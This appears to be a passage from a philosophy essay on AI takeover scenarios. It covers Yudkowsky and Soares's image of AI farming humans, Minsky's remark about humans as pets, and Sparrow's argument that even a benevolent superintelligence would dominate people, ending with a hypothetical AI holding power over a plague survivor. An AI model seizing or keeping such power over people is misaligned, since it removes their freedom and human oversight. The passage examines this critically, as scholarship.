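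Yudkowsky and Soares compare the farms in which an AI might keep people with what people have done to chickens to get cheap eggs and meat. In their view, an AI would treat us well only if it cared at least a little about us, and not just about what we supplied. They don't claim that such farms would be justified. Their prediction is a reason not to assume that anyone who needs us will give us good lives, since a keeper might breed people for their usefulness without making their lives worth living.

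The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster even if the AI were kind. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination, on which someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices without having to answer to your interests. A kind owner still has that power over a pet. Sparrow thinks an AI that never wanted to harm us would still dominate us if it were able to harm us. He concludes that if superintelligent AI is a real prospect, a concern for freedom gives us strong reason to halt the research that might produce it.

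If Sparrow is right, raising Ruth's total from +40 to +80 doesn't give her everything she is owed, because she still depends on the AI's goodwill. But his argument is mainly about whether to create such an AI when people could otherwise remain free. Ruth would have died without it, so she could reasonably prefer living under its power. Her complaint would be much stronger if the AI kept that power after the plague.
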